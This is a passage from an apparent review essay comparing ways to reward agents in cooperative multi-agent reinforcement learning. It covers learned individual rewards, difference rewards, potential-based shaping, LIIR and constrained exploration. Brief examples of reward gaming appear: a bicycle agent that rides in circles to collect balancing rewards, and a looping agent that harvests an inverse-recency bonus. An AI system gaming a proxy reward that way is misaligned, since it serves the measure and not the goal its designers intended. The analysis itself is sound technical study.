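An agent could base its prediction of its teammate's actions on up to three things: its own location, its teammate's location, and the location of the food or prey. Liu and colleagues tested models using seven of the eight possible combinations. The simplest model used none of the three and recorded only how often the teammate took each action. They compared the objective-reward team with the individual-reward team in Food-Shelter and with the same-reward team in Pursuit. Learning a reward gave a higher score with all seven models in both worlds.

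More detailed models weren't always better. In Food-Shelter, every model that included the agent's own location did worse than the simplest one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the food-gathering agent moves around so much that it has trouble learning such a model. Food-Shelter has 6,125 combinations of the three locations, more than the number of steps in a run, so an agent would see many of them rarely or never. More detail helped in Pursuit, even though its grid has more combinations. This is probably partly because every chase starts from the same position, so the agents repeatedly see the same situations. Detail is also more valuable in Pursuit because each agent needs to know how its teammate will respond to both the prey and itself.

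For their main experiments, the researchers used the model that had performed best in each world. Learned rewards raised the score with every model, so this choice matters little for that claim, but it matters more for the claim about specialization. With the chosen Food-Shelter model, which used only the teammate's location, one agent's coefficient became positive and the other's negative. With the most detailed model, the coefficients separated somewhat, but on average both stayed negative. Whether one agent learns to explore therefore depends partly on how well it can predict the other.

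### Stability and larger teams

Because each agent's learning changes the other's environment, the rewards might never settle. To check, Liu and colleagues plotted the specialization ratio over time in 100 runs of Food-Shelter, at depth 5 with 500 simulations. The ratio approached 1 in a larger share of runs for the individual-reward team than for the objective-reward team. In those runs, one agent came to focus on food and the other on the shelter.

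That is good evidence of stable behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the learned rewards converge. Two agents can keep the same jobs while their coefficients continue to change. The journal version plots the coefficients over time, but only as averages over 100 runs, which can be steady while individual runs drift. No theorem establishes convergence here either, because the proof by Sorg and colleagues covers neither teams nor UCT.

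All of these results come from pairs of agents. Liu and colleagues point out that the computation each agent needs for reward learning doesn't grow with the team, but the number of updates it needs might. In a team of ten, every agent would still learn from one shared score that depended mostly on what the other nine did, so each might need far more experience to find out whether its own exploring had helped. Researchers have since added individual learned rewards to other multi-agent algorithms, and *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes them as especially important when the team's reward is sparse. In larger teams, a sparse shared reward would give each agent even less to learn from.

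## Choosing between learned individual rewards and other ways to reward a team

Giving every agent the team score is the simplest way to reward a team. The designer already has the score, and no agent can gain by working against the others. But a shared score doesn't show which agent earned it. If one agent gathers food while the other wanders, both receive a reward of 1.

Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a problem of signal and noise, in which the other agents' actions obscure one agent's contribution more as the team grows. Designers have several remedies besides learned rewards, and each needs a different kind of knowledge.

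### Paying each agent for its own contribution

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed the difference reward, which pays an agent the team's score minus the score the team would have had without that agent's contribution:

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

Here $z$ is what the whole team did, $G$ is the team's score, and $z_{-i}$ is the same situation with agent $i$'s contribution removed. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ does, so when the agent raises its own reward, it raises the team's score by the same amount.

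In an illustrative example from Food-Shelter (the numbers are not from the papers), agent 1 makes a 12-step trip and gathers one item of food. Agent 2 stays and repairs the shelter, which is still broken for a total of 3 steps. The team scores 1 − 3 = −2. Without agent 1, the team would have no food and would score −3. Without agent 2, the shelter would be broken for about 10 steps, and the team would score about 1 − 10 = −9.

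| | Agent 1 (food) | Agent 2 (shelter) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | −2 | −2 |
| Difference reward | −2 − (−3) = 1 | −2 − (−9) = 7 |

The shared reward makes the trip look like a failure for both agents, while the difference reward credits each agent for useful work.

Devlin and colleagues tested difference rewards on a much larger team. In their task, 100 agents each choose one of five sections of a beach. A section with $x$ agents scores $xe^{-x/7}$, which is highest at seven agents, and the team's score is the sum over sections. Because 100 agents are far too many for all five sections to score well, the best arrangement puts seven on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth.

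The formula shows why agents might find that arrangement with one reward and miss it with another. An agent that joins a section with seven people lowers that section's score from about 2.58 to 2.55. If agents are rewarded with their own section's score, the newcomer still gets 2.55, so it has a strong incentive to join. With a difference reward, it would get about −0.02 for joining that section and about −0.0003 for joining the crowded one, so it prefers the crowded section. In the experiments, agents rewarded with their section's score did poorly, agents rewarded with the team score did significantly better, and agents with difference rewards did significantly better again.

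The designer must be able to work out what would have happened without the agent. On the beach this is easy, because only one section's score changes. In Food-Shelter, removing an agent changes everything that follows, because the food it gathered would still be there and the shelter it repaired would still be broken. The agents have a perfect model of the world and could simulate this, but doing so would take time they could spend planning.

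Difference rewards would probably not have helped the planners in Food-Shelter much. Each planner compares its possible plans using the same fixed prediction of what its teammate will do. If the designer subtracts the score the team would have earned without the agent over the whole plan, every plan loses the same expected amount, so the ranking of plans doesn't change. Food beyond the planning depth still doesn't appear in any plan. The critic-agents might benefit more, because each one adjusts its coefficient using rewards that its teammate may have earned, but Liu and colleagues did not test that combination.

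### Adding a bonus that leaves the best behaviour alone

Potential-based shaping keeps the team score and adds a bonus for moving to better states. The designer writes a potential function $\Phi$ that estimates how desirable each state is, and the agent receives

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of its usual reward when it moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount per step.

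The subtraction prevents a well-known problem. Devlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers wanted an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination and rewarded it for every step it stayed balanced. The agent learned to ride in circles. A potential-based bonus can't reward circling in this way, because it subtracts the value of each state when the agent leaves it.

Potential-based shaping never changes which policy is optimal for a single agent. With several agents, it leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, although it can change which one the agents learn. This guarantee is limited because some equilibria are poor. In Peshkin and colleagues' example, taking the safe payoff of 5 would still be an equilibrium after any amount of shaping.

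A potential function could help a short-sighted agent in Food-Shelter. Suppose the designer sets $\Phi$ to −0.1 times the distance to the food. With a discount of 0.95, a step from seven squares away to six earns a bonus of 0.95 × (−0.6) + 0.7 = 0.13, while standing still at seven earns 0.035. The larger bonus gives the agent a reason to walk towards the food even when it can't plan far enough ahead to reach it.

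But the designer must know that distance to food matters and decide which agent should care about it. If both agents get this bonus, it draws both away from the shelter. Devlin and colleagues handled the same issue in the beach task by assigning each agent to a section in advance, according to its number. With this hand-written potential added to difference rewards, agents in the single-step version of the task converged 23.8 times faster than with difference rewards alone. They also tried using the score the team would have without the agent as the potential, which requires no such knowledge. This did better than the plain team score but worse than the team score with the hand-written potential.

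Liu and colleagues' inverse-recency feature needs no map or assigned roles, but it isn't potential-based. An agent circling a ten-square loop always arrives at a square it last visited ten steps earlier, so with a coefficient of +0.05 it can collect a reward of 0.045 per step indefinitely.

### What the guarantee costs

In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, Sorg and colleagues worked out what a designer loses by using only potential-based rewards. They compared these rewards with leaf evaluation, an old technique from computer chess. A program that can look only a few moves ahead estimates how good the last position in each line of play is, and adds that estimate to the line's value. These last positions are the leaves of the search tree.

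The two methods turn out to be equivalent. Over a plan of $H$ steps, a potential-based bonus built from a function $L$ adds up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma L(s_{t+1}) - L(s_t)\right] = \gamma^H L(s_H) - L(s_0)$$

because each intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Every plan starts from the same state, so $L(s_0)$ makes no difference to the choice, and what remains is a score for the last state.

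General rewards can do everything that potential-based rewards can, and more. For example, if two plans have the same length and start and end in the same places but go through different squares, a general reward can favour one of them, while a potential-based bonus must treat them alike.

That extra freedom doesn't help an agent that considers every possible future up to its planning depth and has no other limit, because the right leaf scores fully correct for the limited depth. It can help planners that sample futures. Their estimates are noisy, and UCT's early simulations include many bad moves, which lower the estimated value of good plans. These errors arise throughout the tree, so scoring only the last state can't correct them.

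Sorg and colleagues tested this in their 5 × 5 mazes, where pits send the agent back to the start. They used PGRD to learn both kinds of reward, so the comparison didn't depend on a designer's guesses. Leaf scores did worse than the near-optimal general rewards. They also helped less as the planner looked further ahead, and UCT agents with learned leaf scores performed better at depth 5 than at depth 15. At depth 5, the learned leaf scores even did better than leaf scores set to the true long-run value of each state.

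The drawback of a general reward is that it is not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. The critic-agent evaluates a reward by the team score it leads to, which gives some protection, but gradient learning can still converge to a poor reward.

This result also raises doubt about how much Food-Shelter needed a general reward. The planners in Liu and colleagues' tests were limited mainly by their depth, which leaf scores are good at correcting, so a learned potential for each agent might also have done well. But each potential would have required learning many values instead of a single coefficient, and the right values would have changed as the teammate changed.

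### How Liu and colleagues set their method apart

Both team papers contrast the optimal rewards problem with three other approaches. The main point is that an optimal reward depends on the agents' limitations.

Liu and colleagues object that collective intelligence, the research programme that produced difference rewards, ignores agents' limitations and focuses on strategic settings. This is only partly fair. The formula for a difference reward is the same for a clever agent and a simple one, but its main benefit is to help agents that can't tell their own effect on the score from everyone else's, which is also a limitation. "Strategic" is also an odd description of the work that Devlin and colleagues cite, which includes coordinating rovers and satellites that all serve one designer.

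Mechanism design, a more distant alternative, sets rules, such as those of an auction, that lead participants with their own interests to serve an overall goal. Liu and colleagues rightly contrast it with their approach, noting that it typically assumes a central auctioneer and agents that know and can report their own preferences. But a designer would rarely have to choose between mechanism design and learned individual rewards. In a common-payoff team, the designer decides what the agents want, so there are no private preferences to uncover.

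"Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams" also mentions work by Sequeira and colleagues on rewards that give agents a kind of social awareness. The paper's objection is that this work showed only weak mitigation, meaning that it didn't count the effort of finding the rewards. That objection is about how the researchers tested the rewards and doesn't show that the rewards are worse.

### Learning rewards for agents that learn

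PGRD works only with agents that plan, which requires a model of the world. Many agents have no such model and improve their policies directly from experience. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended the optimal rewards idea to these agents.

Their agent has two sets of adjustable numbers: $\theta$ determines its policy, and $\eta$ determines a bonus that it adds to the objective reward. After each stretch of experience, the agent first improves its policy according to the guidance reward, which is the objective reward plus the bonus:

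$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J^{G}(\theta,\eta)$$

It then adjusts the bonus according to the objective reward alone:

$$\eta' = \eta + \beta\, \nabla_{\theta'}J^{O}(\theta')\,\nabla_\eta\theta'$$

$J^G$ and $J^O$ are the expected totals of guidance reward and objective reward, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The last factor, $\nabla_\eta\theta'$, measures how a different bonus would have changed the agent's latest policy update. This method therefore traces the effect of a reward through a step of learning rather than through planning, as PGRD does.

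Zheng and colleagues tested the learned bonus on 15 Atari games. Agents with the bonus did better than ordinary agents on all 15, and by more than 10 percent on nine. They also beat agents with a small constant bonus for staying alive on 13 of the games. These results somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because Zheng and colleagues searched over settings for each game and plotted the best, while the ordinary agents kept their default settings.

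A second test, on simulated robots, avoided that problem by using the same settings for every task. The researchers made the tasks harder by giving the objective reward only every 20 steps. The learned bonus improved results on four of the five robots and worsened them on the other, a four-legged "ant". The researchers compared agents given equal steps of experience rather than equal computing time, so neither test establishes strong mitigation.

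### Individual rewards in StarCraft teams

Du, Han and colleagues (2019), in *LIIR*, brought this method to teams, in battles from the video game StarCraft II. LIIR stands for "learning individual intrinsic reward". Each agent $i$ learns from

$$R_i = R^O + \lambda\, r_i$$

where $r_i$ is its own learned bonus and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. This has the same form as Liu and colleagues' reward, with a learned function in place of the inverse-recency feature. Each agent improves its policy with its own $R_i$, and the learning algorithm adjusts the bonuses to raise the team's reward.

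The idea behind LIIR seems to come from Zheng and colleagues rather than from the team papers. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer called LIIR largely a successor to Zheng and colleagues' work and pointed out Liu and colleagues' 2014 paper as another on the subject. A second reviewer noticed that many of the agents' learned rewards overlapped and asked whether the agents might end up behaving alike. The same question arises in Food-Shelter, where most of the improvement came from having a learned reward at all.

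LIIR did well against the leading methods of its time, but *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style survey, notes that newer methods often outperform it.

Researchers have since looked for better sources of individual rewards. Mai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity*, make teammates compete. A central module gives the agents bonuses of different sizes, ranked from lowest to highest, and learns to adjust them to increase the team's reward. Their agents outperformed earlier methods in StarCraft and simulated football. Their algorithm also keeps the bonuses apart, which addresses the overlap that the reviewer noticed in LIIR. But it does so even for tasks that, like Pursuit, don't benefit from different rewards.

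*Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* bases its bonuses on human-readable rules, such as "a badly wounded soldier should move rather than attack." An agent loses more reward the further its choices are from the rules. The designer needs data to extract the rules from, so the method suits someone who already knows something about good play.

Like difference rewards, the rewards in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) depend on what an agent's action changed. To prepare teams for unfamiliar opponents, Kim and colleagues reward an agent for changes that are likely to affect how the opponents respond later and that also matter to the team's success. In their simulated battles, two standard methods won about 60 percent of games against the strategies they had trained on and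 about 20 percent against new ones. Kim and colleagues' rewards improved results against both.

### When a bonus works against the team

Adding a bonus to the objective reward changes what the agent is trying to maximize. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) explain this problem in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* for single agents that earn a bonus for visiting new places. Early in training every place is new, so an agent may follow an empty corridor to collect bonuses while the objective reward is nearby in another direction. Such a bonus greatly improved performance in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, but reduced it in *James Bond*.

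The problem can be worse in a team. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* that when one agent explores and the team's score drops, its teammates may respond by changing behaviour that was working well. The team's learned cooperation can then collapse.

Their remedy is to stop adding the two rewards together. The agents explore as much as they can, on condition that the team does no worse than it did before:

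$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i J_i^{\text{explore}}(\pi_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^{O}(\pi) \ge J^{O}(\hat\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the team's new set of policies, $\hat\pi$ is its previous one, and $J_i^{\text{explore}}$ is agent $i$'s expected exploration bonus. In practice, the algorithm compares two numbers at each step. One is how much better the team's joint action is than its usual behaviour, judged by the team's reward. The other is how far the agent's exploration exceeds a target, which the researchers call its budget. The agent learns from whichever number is smaller. If an action hurts the team, the first number is negative and usually the smaller one, so the agent learns to serve the team and ignores the novelty. After each round of training, the algorithm looks at the runs that beat the team's recent average and moves the budgets towards the most exploratory of them.

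In one test, eight agents had to pass through a narrow corridor, four from each side. Agents that headed straight for their goals got stuck, so they needed some exploration to learn to make way for each other. When Son and colleagues added the exploration bonus to the team reward, a weight of 0.1 worked well, but 0.02 and 1 did worse. The constrained method did well without such a weight, so it needs less tuning, but it still has a setting for how quickly the budgets change, and the best value differed between tasks.

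This objection applies less directly to Liu and colleagues' agents. Son and colleagues compared their method with fixed weights, whereas a critic-agent lowers its coefficient if exploring tends to precede bad results. But it does this gradually, and acts on a harmful bonus in the meantime. A designer who can't accept a drop in performance while the agents learn would have good reason to prefer the constraint.

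The constraint could also keep a team from improving. In Peshkin and colleagues' game, going on to the second stage is worth 0 on average if the teammate picks between two actions at random. Because that is less than the safe payoff of 5, the constrained method would discourage going on, even though the agents can reach the payoff of 10 only in the second stage.
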